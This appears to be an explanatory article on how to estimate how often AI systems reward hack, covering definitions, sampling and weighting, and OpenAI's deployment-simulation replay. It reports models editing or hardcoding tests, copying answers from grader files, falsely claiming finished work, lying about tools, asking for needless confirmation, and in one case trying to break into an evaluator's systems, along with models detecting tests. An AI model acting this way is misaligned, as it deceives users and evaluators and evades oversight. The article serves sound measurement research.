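# Sampling tasks from real use to estimate how often AI systems reward hack

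## What a reward hacking rate describes, and why the choice of tasks changes it

An AI system reward hacks when it satisfies the measure or check used to judge its work without doing what the person who set the task wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a training method in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results and shifts towards whatever scores well. The reward usually captures its designer's aim only roughly, so a program may score well without achieving that aim at all. Developers now train large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants, partly by reinforcement learning, and researchers find that the models also reward hack after training, when they do work for people.

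Suppose, for example, that a programmer asks an agent (a model that can run commands and edit files) for a function that converts dates from one calendar to another, and supplies five tests. An honest agent works out the conversion rule. An agent that reward hacks writes a function that recognises the five test dates and returns the expected answers, or it edits the test file so that every test passes. All of these approaches pass the five tests, but only the honest agent's function can convert other dates. *Dependency Fabrication in Repository Deployment Agents* (2026) gives hardcoded answers and altered tests as its examples of reward hacking by coding agents.

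A reward hacking rate is the share of a stated set of units (replies, work sessions or tasks) in which reward hacking occurs. Published estimates range from a few dozen cases per 100,000 chatbot replies to more than half of all runs on some test suites. Models and definitions differ, but much of the spread comes from which tasks researchers chose. A rate describes only the set it was measured on, unless someone shows how that set relates to a larger one.

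### What counts as a hack

In 2022 Skalse, Howe, Krasheninnikov and Krueger published the first formal definition of reward hacking. It distinguishes a proxy reward, which the system optimises, from a true reward, which represents what the designer wants. Hacking occurs when optimising the proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward.

For most tasks nobody can compute the true reward, but Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a small task where it can be computed. The model receives some numbers and a target, and must write an expression that uses each number once and equals the target. Given 3, 7 and 25 and the target 46, for example, it could write 25 + 3 × 7. One file holds the puzzle, another holds the test, and the model can edit both. The proxy reward is 1 when the test passes. The true reward is 1 when the expression follows the rules and equals the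 original target. A run is a hack when the proxy reward is 1 and the true reward is 0. One model that they trained learned to rewrite the test so that it always passed, and did so in up to 96.3% of runs. Another learned to change the target to a number it could reach, and did so in about 60% of runs.

Khalifa and colleagues therefore define reward hacking by its outcome. *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?* (2026) defines it by what the agent does, so an agent that alters the tests has hacked even if its final answer is correct. The rates in that study include episodes that Khalifa and colleagues would have left out.

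A reward hacking rate also depends on how far an attempt must get before it counts. *Incident-Arena* (2026), a set of repair tasks for agents, uses a language model as a judge, which reads the record of each run and gives it a suspicion score between 0 and 1. Runs that score at least 0.3 count as attempts. These include behaviour such as looking around for solution files, which mostly has no effect on the result. Runs that score at least 0.85 count as exploits, which typically involve a deliberate strategy to pass the checks instead of making the intended repair. An exploit that also earns the award counts as a successful exploit. Each category is a subset of the previous one, so the same runs give three rates, and a stricter definition never gives a higher rate.

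Two government bodies count cheating differently. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports the share of cybersecurity runs in which a model tried, at any point, to get round the scope or rules of the task. That share was 14.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. In the United States, Hamin and Edelman's *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* counts only the runs in which cheating produced a successful solution, and reports a rate of 0.3% on one cybersecurity benchmark. Because only the British figure includes failed attempts, comparing the two doesn't show whether the British tasks provoke more cheating than the American ones.

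### One model, many rates

Even with a fixed definition, the rate depends on the tasks. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models four kinds of multi-step jobs: building data pipelines, searching logs, speeding up programs and reconstructing records from scattered files. Each job can be done honestly but also offers shortcuts. In one, the agent must extract certain identifiers from a 50-megabyte log, which takes roughly eight steps when done honestly. OpenAI's o3 model found the grading program's index in the folder and copied the answers from it in two steps.

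On the same tasks, the share of runs with at least one such exploit ranged from 0% for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek-V3, which has the same architecture and first stage of training as R1-Zero but different later training, exploited in 0.6% of runs. A single model's rate also changed with the tasks. The rate for o3 was 7.5% on data pipelines and 14.5% on speeding up programs. Thaman then made harder variants of every step, with more data, tighter limits and additional hidden checks, but left the available shortcuts unchanged. The median number of tool calls in a successful honest run rose from 12 to 23. The overall rate rose from 11.8% to 19.6% for o3 and from 0% to 1.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet's rise is too small to be significant on its own, but the rate didn't fall for any of the 13 models.

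Changing the checks had an even larger effect. When Thaman removed access to files the agent did not need, protected the grading code and verified each step, the average reward hacking rate across all models fell from 6.5% to 0.8%. The models completed 82.8% of tasks, compared with 83.2% before the changes.

Each of these figures describes o3's rate in one test setting, not its rate in general. Thaman modelled the standard setting on common practice in public benchmarks, where the agent can often access the grading files, and did not try to match the mix of jobs that people bring to coding assistants. With a few hundred scored runs per model, a result of 0% is also compatible with a true rate as high as 1.3%, or 1,300 in 100,000, so a test of this size could miss behaviour that appears in a few hundred of every 100,000 replies.

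Hamin and Edelman's figures also vary with the choice of tasks. They searched the records of past evaluations at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the US standards agency NIST that tests AI models. On SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, one type of successful cheating made up 0.1% of the records and another type 0.2%. On an internal benchmark of security flaws, successful cheating made up 4.8%, because a weakness in the grading gave models credit for exploiting the flaw when they instead crashed the target server with a flood of requests. All of these figures are lower bounds.

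### Sampling terms and the weighted rate

Survey statisticians have terms for specifying what a percentage is a percentage of, and these terms apply directly to reward hacking rates. The *target population* is the full set of uses that the rate should describe, such as every task people gave a coding assistant in March. The *sampling frame* is the list from which researchers draw tasks, such as the logs that the company kept and is allowed to use. The *coverage gap* is the part of the population that is missing from the frame. Each task in the frame has an *inclusion probability*, which is its chance of entering the sample. Each sampled task has a *weight*, which is the number of tasks in the population that it represents, usually one divided by its inclusion probability. A *stratum* is a group of tasks that researchers sample and measure separately. They then combine the results from all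 strata according to each one's share of use.

The combination is a weighted average. If group *h* makes up a share *W*<sub>h</sub> of all use, and the model hacks on a share *r*<sub>h</sub> of the tasks in that group, then

overall rate = *W*<sub>1</sub>*r*<sub>1</sub> + *W*<sub>2</sub>*r*<sub>2</sub> + … + *W*<sub>k</sub>*r*<sub>k</sub>,

where the shares add up to 1. Consider an invented model that hacks on 30% of tasks whose check is faulty and on 0.2% of all other tasks. A test designer, who wants to see plenty of both, makes half the test set faulty. In real use, let 2% of tasks have a faulty check.

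| Group | Hacking rate | Share of test set | Adds to test-set rate | Share of real use | Adds to real-use rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty check | 30% | 50% | 15.0% | 2% | 0.60% |
| All other tasks | 0.2% | 50% | 0.1% | 98% | 0.196% |
| Total | | 100% | 15.1% | 100% | 0.80% |

The model behaves identically in both columns, but the totals differ by a factor of 19. Three quarters of the hacks in real use come from the 2% of tasks with faulty checks, so an error in the 2% estimate changes the real-use rate almost in proportion. If the true share were 4%, the rate would be 1.39%.

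The mix of tasks can also reverse a comparison between models. Suppose a second model hacks on 10% of the tasks with faulty checks and 1% of the rest. It hacks less often than the first model on the half-and-half test set (5.5% against 15.1%), but more often in real use (1.18% against 0.80%), because nearly all real tasks are ordinary ones, where the second model has the higher hacking rate.

A sample that overrepresents some tasks can still be used to estimate the overall rate if we know how many logged tasks each sampled task represents. Suppose a log contains one million tasks, 20,000 of them with faulty checks, and we draw 1,000 tasks from each group. Each sampled task with a faulty check then represents 20 tasks, and each of the others represents 980. If the model hacks 30% of the tasks with faulty checks and 0.2% of the others, the expected sample contains 300 hacks from the first group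 and 2 from the second. The raw share is 302 out of 2,000, or 15.1%. The weighted count is 300 × 20 + 2 × 980 = 7,960 hacks in a million tasks, or 0.80%, which matches the rate in the full log. However, the two hacks from the second group account for about a quarter of this estimate, and if the sample had happened to include four, the estimate would have been 0.99%.

Most test suites cannot be corrected this way. An invented task never had an inclusion probability, and a task picked because an earlier model failed on it had a probability that depended on that failure. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes measurements of another type of misbehaviour on both a selected set and a representative sample. The selected set contains difficult conversations, built around cases that existing models handled badly. On the harassment part of that set, GPT-5.5 gave disallowed output about 18%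 of the time. On a sample meant to represent ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the estimate was 0.056% of turns, roughly 320 times lower. OpenAI warns that error rates on the difficult set do not represent average traffic. The first rate cannot be reweighted to give the second, because nobody knows how many ordinary conversations each difficult one represents.

### Turns, sessions and tasks

Researchers can count hacks per turn (one reply by the model), per session (a whole conversation or piece of work), per task or per user. Converting between these rates requires knowing how the hacks are spread across sessions, tasks and users, which a rate per turn doesn't show.

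Take 260 hacked turns in every 100,000, which is close to the rate of false claims of finished work that Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, measured in ChatGPT traffic. Let every session have 20 turns, so that 100,000 turns make 5,000 sessions. If each turn is hacked or clean independently of the others, the chance that a session contains at least one hack is

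1 − (1 − 0.0026)<sup>20</sup> ≈ 5.1%,

or about 250 sessions. At the other extreme, the hacks could fill whole sessions from the first turn to the last. Then 13 sessions contain all 260 of them, and 0.26% of sessions are affected. Real behaviour probably lies between the two, because a model that has once claimed to have run an analysis has some reason to keep up the claim in later replies. For a company that wants to know how many customers met the problem, 0.26% and 5.1% are very different answers, and both fit the same count of turns.

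The unit also affects how the sample should be drawn. Williams and colleagues drew turns uniformly, so a conversation of 40 turns was 20 times as likely to be sampled as a conversation of two. This is correct for estimating a rate per turn. Estimating a rate per conversation from such a sample requires weighting each conversation by one over its number of turns. It also requires labels for the whole conversation, but the judges in this study labelled only the final reply in each excerpt.

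In agent work, a single turn can include even more. Williams and colleagues note that a typical run by a coding agent can involve hundreds of tool calls, and all of them may fall between one user message and the next. A per-turn rate can therefore cover much more work for a coding agent than for a chatbot. AISI labels both whole runs and single actions, so reward hacking can be counted either way. If only one rate can be reported, a rate per session or per task is usually closer to what users care about, since one faked result can spoil the whole piece of work.

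### Which tasks belong in the denominator

A model can game a check only if the task has one, so a reward hacking rate can be a share of all tasks or a share of only the tasks with a check the model could game.

Suppose people give a model 100,000 tasks, 25,000 of them contain such a check, and the model hacks in 500 of those. The rate is 0.5% of all tasks and 2% of the tasks with a check. The lower figure measures how much reward hacking the company's users receive overall. It rises when users move from conversation to coding, even if the model stays the same. The higher figure changes less under such a shift and is closer to describing the model's own tendency to hack. An engineer who has just been told that all tests pass may instead want to know what share of passes are false. If 10,000 of the 25,000 tasks with a check end in a pass, including all 500 hacks, that share is 5%.

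The narrower denominator is harder to use because someone has to decide which checks a model could game. The description of Thaman's log-search task did not mention the index of answers, so a reviewer who read only the description would have seen nothing to exploit. If researchers recognise gameable checks mainly by the fact that some model gamed them, the rate comes out too high, because the denominator leaves out tasks on which models could have hacked but didn't. A stronger model may also find a way round a check that everyone had considered sound, and the denominator then has to change from one model to the next. Counting all tasks avoids these judgements. If researchers publish the number of hacks and both task totals, readers can compute either rate, but they cannot work out the rate for all use from the rate on gameable tasks alone.

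### Use without an explicit reward

Most everyday requests come with no test, grader or score. For example, a user might ask for a summary of a contract, read it and move on. Researchers who study these requests cannot look for cases where the AI passed a check but failed the task, so they count behaviours that resemble reward hacking from the user's point of view.

Williams and colleagues tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour in ChatGPT conversations, and four of them come close to the idea:

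- *Misrepresenting work completion*: the model claims to have finished the task or answered the question and has not.
- *Calculator hacking*: the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had carried out a search.
- *Lying about tools*: the model misstates what a tool returned, or invents results and attributes them to a tool.
- *Claiming background work*: the model tells the user that it is working on something in the background when it is not.

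Other categories in their list, such as hiding uncertainty or claiming to have had experiences in the physical world, concern honesty in general and are less connected to any particular task.

The four behaviours arguably count as reward hacking because the user's reading of the reply serves as the check. A reply that says all forty references are correct will satisfy most readers, whether or not the model looked any of them up. If it looked up none, the user sees a sign of success without the success, like a programmer who sees five passed tests for code that doesn't work. Williams and colleagues take this view of at least one category, calculator hacking, which they describe as a new form of reward hacking.

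*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues against using the term for two different things. The first is exploiting a badly specified reward during training, which nobody can diagnose without knowing the reward function. The second, which the post calls task gaming, is cheating on a task that someone has described to the model in words. The two often occur together, but either can occur alone. For example, a training reward can encourage flattery even when there is no task to cheat on, and training on documents about reward hacking can lead to task gaming without any faulty reward. The post recommends keeping "reward hacking" for the first, partly because repairing the training rewards will not remove cheating that has another cause. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, uses the term for both, but notes in a footnote, quoted in the discussion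 below the post, that a model receives no reward for its score on METR's tests.

A narrower objection, which is harder to dismiss, is that a model can cheat without doing well on any measure. Suppose a user writes "fix this bug and don't cheat", and the model deletes the failing test and openly says so. It has met neither the instruction nor the user's wishes, and it hasn't fooled anyone.

Estimating a rate from real use doesn't require settling the dispute about origins. A record of a conversation shows what the model did but not which training reward produced it, so any such rate is a rate of behaviour. The narrower objection does affect what to count. It suggests including a false claim of finished work, which a user could take as proof, and excluding a shortcut that the model openly admits. It is also a reason to report each category separately. In the GPT-5.4 traffic that Williams and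 colleagues measured, false claims of completion were about seven times as common as calculator hacking, so the total depends heavily on whether a study counts those claims.

### Whose intent the model violates

Evaluators have a second reason to keep test results and real use apart. Hamin and Edelman define cheating on an evaluation as exploiting a gap between what a task is meant to measure and how its designers built it, in a way that undermines the measurement. In the background to their work, NIST explains that what matters is the evaluator's intent, not whether the model broke a stated rule or understood what the evaluator expected. NIST treats a model's willingness to violate the spirit of a user's instructions as a separate issue that is important for real-world use.

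A benchmark's cheating rate can include behavior that users would accept and leave out behavior that violates their trust. Hamin and Edelman found that some models cheated on SWE-bench Verified by installing a more recent version of the software, in which the developers had already fixed the bug. This ruins the measurement, because the benchmark should show whether a model can fix the bug itself, but a programmer with the same bug might be glad to learn that an upgrade solves it. Conversely, a model that fails a task and tells the user that it succeeded has violated the user's trust without affecting a score computed by a hidden test. So even if a benchmark drew its tasks from real use in perfect proportion, its cheating rate could still differ from the rate at which users get less than they asked for, unless its labels changed too.

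### What deliberately hard test sets are for

Difficult or artificial tasks are still useful for purposes that a representative sample suits badly, most obviously finding rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A random sample of one million conversations has less than a 10% chance of containing one case. Unusual conditions can bring such behaviour out quickly. AISI once misconfigured a cybersecurity task, making it impossible to solve, and the model under test wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation systems. The model did no damage, but ordinary use might not have revealed this behaviour for a long time.

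Hard tests also take fewer runs to tell models apart. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task goes beyond its authorised target. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, did so in 48% of cases, and the new GPT-6 Astra in none. Twenty runs of each model would be enough to see a difference of that size. In ordinary traffic, telling a rate of 2 per 100,000 from a rate of 4 per 100,000 takes about 1.2 million turns from each model, by the usual statistical standards. Thaman's harder variants also give evidence about why models take shortcuts, which a sample of traffic does poorly. They keep the shortcuts the same and change only the amount of honest work.

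Researchers can use a result from a hard test set in an estimate for real use, as the rate for one group of tasks in the weighted average. To do this, they need to know what share of real tasks belongs to that group, and the test tasks have to resemble the real ones in it. They can't infer much about a user's risk from a rate of 48% on impossible tasks until they know how often users set such tasks, and they can only learn that from records of what people actually ask.

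## Drawing tasks from usage logs and replaying them with a new model

A random draw from usage logs gives every kind of task its correct share of the sample, so researchers don't have to sort the tasks or estimate how common each kind is. Suppose again that a model hacks on 30% of tasks with a faulty check and on 0.2% of all others. If researchers draw 100,000 tasks uniformly from a log of ten million in which 2% have a faulty check, the sample will contain about 2,000 such tasks. The expected number of hacks is 600 from this group and 196 from the rest, for an overall rate of 0.80%, the same as in the full log. Each sampled task represents 100 logged ones, and this weight is the same for every task, so it cancels out of the percentage.

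Estimates are also less precise for rarer types of task. A type that makes up one in 100,000 of all use will appear about once in this sample, however badly the model behaves on it. The logs also show only what existing models did, which is a problem for a company that wants to know how a new model will behave before releasing it. Replay addresses this problem. Researchers cut off a logged conversation after one of the user's messages and let the new model write the next reply. OpenAI calls the method deployment simulation, and the study by Williams and colleagues is its most detailed test.

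### From a logged message to a forecast

Williams and colleagues first draw user turns uniformly from recent conversations with a model in use. Suppose a user asked ChatGPT to check forty references, received an answer, and then asked which of the books were out of print. If the researchers draw the second question, the prefix consists of the first question, the older model's answer and the second question. They discard everything after that, including the older model's second answer. They then give the prefix to the candidate model, which the company is considering for release, in an environment that resembles the real product, and record its reply.

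An automated audit then searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody is tracking yet, and the researchers add any it finds to their list of categories. For each category, they write a prompt that tells a judge what to look for, and then they freeze the prompts. The share of replies that the judge flags is the forecast. If the company releases the model, the researchers run the same judge with the same prompts on the model's real conversations and compare the two rates.

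Freezing the judge means that a gap between forecast and outcome cannot come from a change in labeling. But a judge that misses half of all false claims will miss about half of them both times, so the forecast will look accurate even though both rates are too low. The comparison therefore tests only how well replay predicts the number of replies the judge will flag.

The evidence that the audit finds new behaviours comes mainly from one case. Calculator hacking (arithmetic presented as a web search) first appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues later simulated that release and found that the audit would have caught the behaviour in advance. Calculator hacking was the only new kind of misalignment they knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied, and it was fairly common, so the case provides little evidence about whether the audit would catch rarer behaviours.

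For GPT-5.4, they predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 3 of every 100,000 turns, and the audit of roughly 700,000 real conversations found none. They derived this threshold from the sample size. A behaviour at that rate would be expected to occur 20 times in the sample, with about a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than 10 times. This assumes that the audit would detect any behaviour that occurs at least 10 times.

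### The test on GPT-5.4

The full study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, with roughly 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, and 700,000 from GPT-5.4. All came from users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and the researchers excluded several kinds of traffic, such as conversations with attached files. They tracked 20 categories, nine on misalignment and the rest on disallowed content and sensitive conversations. For GPT-5.4, they replayed conversations from GPT-5.2. They also made forecasts after the fact for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2.

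Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic, and on April 20 they registered new forecasts. Nobody on the team looked at the production outcomes until the next day, so the forecasts in the main analysis were blind to the outcomes, although they were not made entirely before release. After seeing the outcomes, the team found two errors in the comparison figures, both of which had favoured their method. One error put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 turns instead of 267.7. The results below use the corrected figures unless stated otherwise.

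They compared the simulation with two simpler forecasts. One uses the difficult prompts from OpenAI's system cards, and the other assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the previous one.

Replay was better than the difficult prompts at predicting whether a behaviour would become more or less common. Across the three releases, the rate of a disallowed-content category changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction in 12 of them (92%) and the difficult prompts in 7 (54%). Three of the difficult prompts' six failures were for extremist content. No model produced any in response to those prompts, so they predicted no change each time, while the rate in real use rose, fell and rose again. The comparison doesn't include any category close to reward hacking, because the difficult prompts cover only disallowed content. Across all 20 categories,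 replay predicted the direction of changes this large 84% of the time.

Against the assumption that nothing changes, replay showed no overall advantage. The researchers scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed count. If the forecast rate is *p* and the judge flags *K* of *N* turns, the score is

−[*K* log *p* + (*N* − *K*) log(1 − *p*)] / *N*,

and a lower score is better. Replay scored better than the previous model's rate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The blind forecasts from April 20, before the corrections, did not show a significant advantage either (p = 0.20).

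A few common behaviours largely decided this result because they have the most influence on the score. Replay gained most on lying about tools, but it lost almost exactly as much on fabricated facts, where it forecast 127 cases per 100,000 turns and the real rate was 322. It also lost a little over half that amount on calculator hacking. A developer who cares about one behaviour should therefore look at the forecast for that behaviour, since the average is a poor guide to it.

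Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91, on a logarithmic scale, between forecast and actual rates across 60 pairs of category and release. This is weak evidence that the forecasts are accurate, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every release, so almost any sensible forecast will correlate strongly with the outcome. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for replay and 0.87 for reusing GPT-5.2's rates.

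Replay is more useful when behaviour changes. In 8 of the 11 GPT-5.4 categories whose rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay forecast was closer to the actual rate than the previous model's rate was. Among the more stable categories, it was closer in 3 of 9. Before release, a developer can't know which categories will change, only where the forecast differs from the old rate. For GPT-5.4, the two differed by a factor of three or more in four categories. Three of these moved in the predicted direction, but calculator hacking, which had the largest predicted change, moved in the opposite direction.

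### Forecasts for the behaviours closest to reward hacking

Besides the four categories described earlier, a fifth category, *confirmation hacking*, resembles reward hacking. In these cases, the model asks for needless confirmation or clarification instead of completing the task. The rates below are per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2 in real use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in real use |
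|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresenting work completion | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Confirmation hacking | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Claiming background work | 16.0 | 12.1 | 8.3 |

Replay worked best for lying about tools. This behaviour became more than three times as common as it was with GPT-5.2, and replay forecast the new rate to within 5%. Replay also predicted most of the fall in confirmation hacking. False claims of completed work hardly changed in frequency, and for these GPT-5.2's rate was a better forecast than replay.

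Replay predicted a steep fall in calculator hacking, but the rate tripled, so the forecast was 21 times too low. Chance cannot explain a gap this large. The GPT-5.2 sample held about 200,000 conversations, so the predicted rate of 1.7 per 100,000 amounts to three or four flagged replies. At the rate GPT-5.4 later showed, the same sample would have produced about 70.

A total can hide such a miss. The five forecasts add up to 516 flags per 100,000 turns and the five outcomes to 527, a difference of only 2%. (One reply can receive more than one flag, so these are not counts of replies.) If a company published only the total, its forecast of reward hacking would look almost perfect, even though it had missed nearly all of one type.

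Errors as large as the one for calculator hacking are unusual. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5. If a behaviour's true rate is 10 per 100,000, an error of this size would give a forecast of 15 or 6.7 per 100,000. OpenAI doesn't expect these experiments to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and says the occasional large errors make the method less trustworthy for release decisions. If a forecast shows a sharp rise, developers have to ask whether the model or the simulation caused it.

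### Separating errors in the environment from changes in use

A forecast from replay can fail because the replay environment differs from the real product or because the old conversations differ from those that the new model will meet. Williams and colleagues separated these errors by running an additional replay after release. Write *r*(5.4→5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 answers prefixes from GPT-5.2's traffic, *r*(5.4→5.4) for the rate when it answers prefixes from its own traffic, and *r*(5.4) for its rate in real use. Then

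*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4) = [*r*(5.4→5.2) / *r*(5.4→5.4)] × [*r*(5.4→5.4) / *r*(5.4)].

The first bracket is the error from prefix shift, since the model and the simulated environment stay the same and only the source of the conversations differs. The second is the error in environment fidelity, since only the environment differs. The two factors multiply, so they can cancel. If the environment halves a rate and the old conversations double it, the forecast will be right by luck.

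The environment accounted for most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast in any category would have been off by a factor of about 2.5. The calculator hacking forecast was off by a factor of 21, so the environment must have contributed a factor of at least 8. Williams and colleagues suspect that most of the fidelity error arose because their software for generating replies differed from the software that serves ChatGPT, and they have since fixed the mismatch. Calculator hacking also requires a working browser tool, and tools whose results depend on the outside world are hard to reproduce. However, the forecast for lying about tools was close, even though that behavior also depends on tools.

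This is fairly encouraging for the method, because engineers can improve an environment but can't collect future conversations. Developers can also measure the environment error before a release by replaying the current model on its own traffic and comparing the result with what the model did in real use.

OpenAI now publishes this comparison in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). When GPT-5.5 was replayed on its own conversations, the median fidelity error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misalignment. Most of the errors for disallowed content were small enough to be due to chance, but several of those for misalignment were not. The categories that resemble reward hacking are in the misalignment group, so the simulation is less reliable for them.

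The card also now compares the simulated rate for the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with GPT-5.5's simulated rate instead of GPT-5.5's rate in real use. If the simulated environment distorts both models' rates by the same factor, the distortion cancels out in the ratio. For example, GPT-5.2 produced 56.0 cases of harassment per 100,000 turns in real use but only 37.6 in simulation, and GPT-5.4 produced 36.5 in simulation. Comparing GPT-5.4's simulated rate with GPT-5.2's real-use rate suggests that harassment would fall by about a third, while comparing the two simulated rates suggests a fall of 3%, to about 54. GPT-5.4's rate in real use was 63.4, so the second forecast was much closer, although it predicted a fall and the rate rose. The correction fails when the environment distorts the two models' rates by different factors, as it might if only one model tends to misuse a particular tool.

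From this comparison, OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.6 Sol would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. It tested each category at a significance level of 0.1 without correcting for the number of tests, so about one in ten categories with no real change would appear to have changed. The simulation showed no calculator hacking, but this is weaker evidence than it would be for another behaviour, because an earlier version of the simulation missed about 95% of the calculator hacking that GPT-5.4 went on to do. OpenAI has since revised the simulation.

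OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but these revisions changed the simulation so much that OpenAI concluded it could not fairly compare the forecasts with the outcomes. To check a forecast, a developer has to keep running the old measurement procedure until the results are in, even if it has built a better one.

Outsiders have had little opportunity to check the figures because OpenAI holds the conversations, the models and the judges. In November 2026 the research organisation Transluce agreed to a six-week pilot in which its staff work inside OpenAI. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, they will examine how well OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations capture behaviours such as deception and reward hacking. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) shows that these evaluations still include deployment simulation.

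### Recent traffic or a long history

Researchers also have to decide how far back to sample conversations. A long window covers more kinds of use and smooths out seasonal changes, such as those around student exams. A short, recent window is closer to how people will use the new model. Williams and colleagues chose the long window for their forecasts and later concluded that recent data might have been better. Their GPT-5.2 conversations ran from December 11 to January 31. They measured GPT-5.4 in use from March 12 to March 26, starting nearly six weeks after the last of those conversations.

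They changed their minds after looking at weekly rates. In a typical category, the rate varied more from week to week under a single model than between one model and the next. The difference between models was larger only in the categories that changed most. OpenAI also changed the system prompt (the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation) during these periods, so some of the weekly variation may reflect new instructions rather than new kinds of requests. Either way, a model's rate in use is not fixed, so a published rate needs dates, and a comparison between two models is safer if both answer prefixes from the same weeks.

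A short window limits the sample more for companies with less traffic. OpenAI can probably draw as many turns from one week as from eight. A smaller company with 50,000 usable turns a week would expect about nine cases of a behaviour that occurs 17.6 times per 100,000 turns, which is the rate of confirmation hacking in GPT-5.4. With so few cases, the company could not distinguish a rise of a third from chance. It may have to accept older conversations to get a larger sample.

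Even the most recent logs contain no examples of uses that don't exist yet. A release may come with a new tool, or the model may be good enough that people start bringing it harder work. This matters for reward hacking because models seem to take more shortcuts as honest work gets harder, as results on Thaman's harder task variants suggest. Williams and colleagues caution that their results come from neighbouring models in one series and do not show that the method would still work after a sudden jump in capability.

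### The older model's work in the prefix

In each replay, the new model writes a single reply. The sample includes both opening questions and later turns of long conversations. In the later turns, the older model wrote all the earlier assistant messages, so the new model is responding to situations it might never have created.

In the example of the user with the forty references, the older model might have claimed to have checked them all when it had checked none. When the user then asks which books are out of print, the new model has to continue a conversation in which "it" has already made a false claim. It can admit this or invent details to match. If the new model would have checked the references in the first place, the replay tests it on a problem it would not have faced. If the new model makes more false claims than the old one, such situations will arise more often in its real use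 than in the replay.

Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Let the new model hack on 0.2% of turns when the conversation so far is clean and on 10% when it already contains a hack. Let 1% of the older model's conversations contain one at the point where the draw lands. The replayed rate is then

0.99 × 0.2% + 0.01 × 10% ≈ 0.30%.

If 3% of the new model's own conversations contain an earlier hack, the rate in real use is 0.49%, and replay understates it by about 40%. If only 0.2% do, the rate in real use is 0.22%, and replay overstates it by about a third. The error makes the new model look more like the old one than it is, so replay tends to understate both improvement and decline.

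Users' messages in the log also depend on how the older model behaved. A user who catches it in a false claim may rephrase the request, demand proof or leave. If they leave, the log has no later turns from them to sample. With a more honest model, they might have stayed and asked for something else.

The test for prefix shift measures all of these effects together, since it compares the same model on the older model's conversations and on its own. For GPT-5.4, the largest difference was the factor of about 2.5 mentioned above, and the problem seems to have been modest for most behaviours. Researchers can only run this test after release, when the new model has conversations of its own. Before release, they can do a partial check by comparing results on opening messages, which contain no work by any model, with results on later turns. If the new model's advantage over the old one is much larger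 on opening messages, inherited work is a plausible reason.

If the new model continued for several turns, with another model playing the user, its own work would replace some of the inherited work. Williams and colleagues tried simulating multiple turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. That result concerns ChatGPT conversations, where one reply often completes a request. In a post about models that work for long periods, OpenAI argues that an evaluation is most useful when it matches real sessions in both length and content. A single reply is too short to show a model slowly building a false account of its progress over a long job.

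### Replayed conversations and the recognition of tests

Replay also reduces a bias in most test suites, where models can often tell that they are being tested. Williams and colleagues gave complete records of GPT-5.2's work to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked it whether each record came from real use or from an evaluation. It classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations. It did the same for 100% of records from a collection of reward hacking tests, which included impossible coding tasks, and for almost as many from ordinary coding and mathematics tests. The copy relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called solution.py. The real conversations that it mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

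A model that can identify a test when asked may not think about being tested while it works. So the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for *metagaming*, which is reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the work. They found it in 0.12% of real conversations, 0.08% of replayed ones and 76% of runs on the reward hacking tests. A judge also rated, from 0 to 100, how strongly this reasoning affected the model's decisions. The average was 73 for the reward hacking tests and below 0.1 for both real and replayed conversations.

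A rate from such a test suite therefore describes how often the model hacks when it is thinking about the grader. That could be useful, but the rate in real use could be higher or lower. A model may behave unusually well if it thinks an impossible task is a check on its honesty, or look for a hidden trick if it thinks the task is a puzzle.

Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied how agents respond to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle during a long task. All six models they tested did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real situations, which is the less expected direction of bias. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling it what the evaluation was for changed the results substantially, and correct and incorrect descriptions changed them in opposite directions.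 The gap between evaluation and real use was largest for models that most often stated a wrong purpose for the evaluation in their reasoning.

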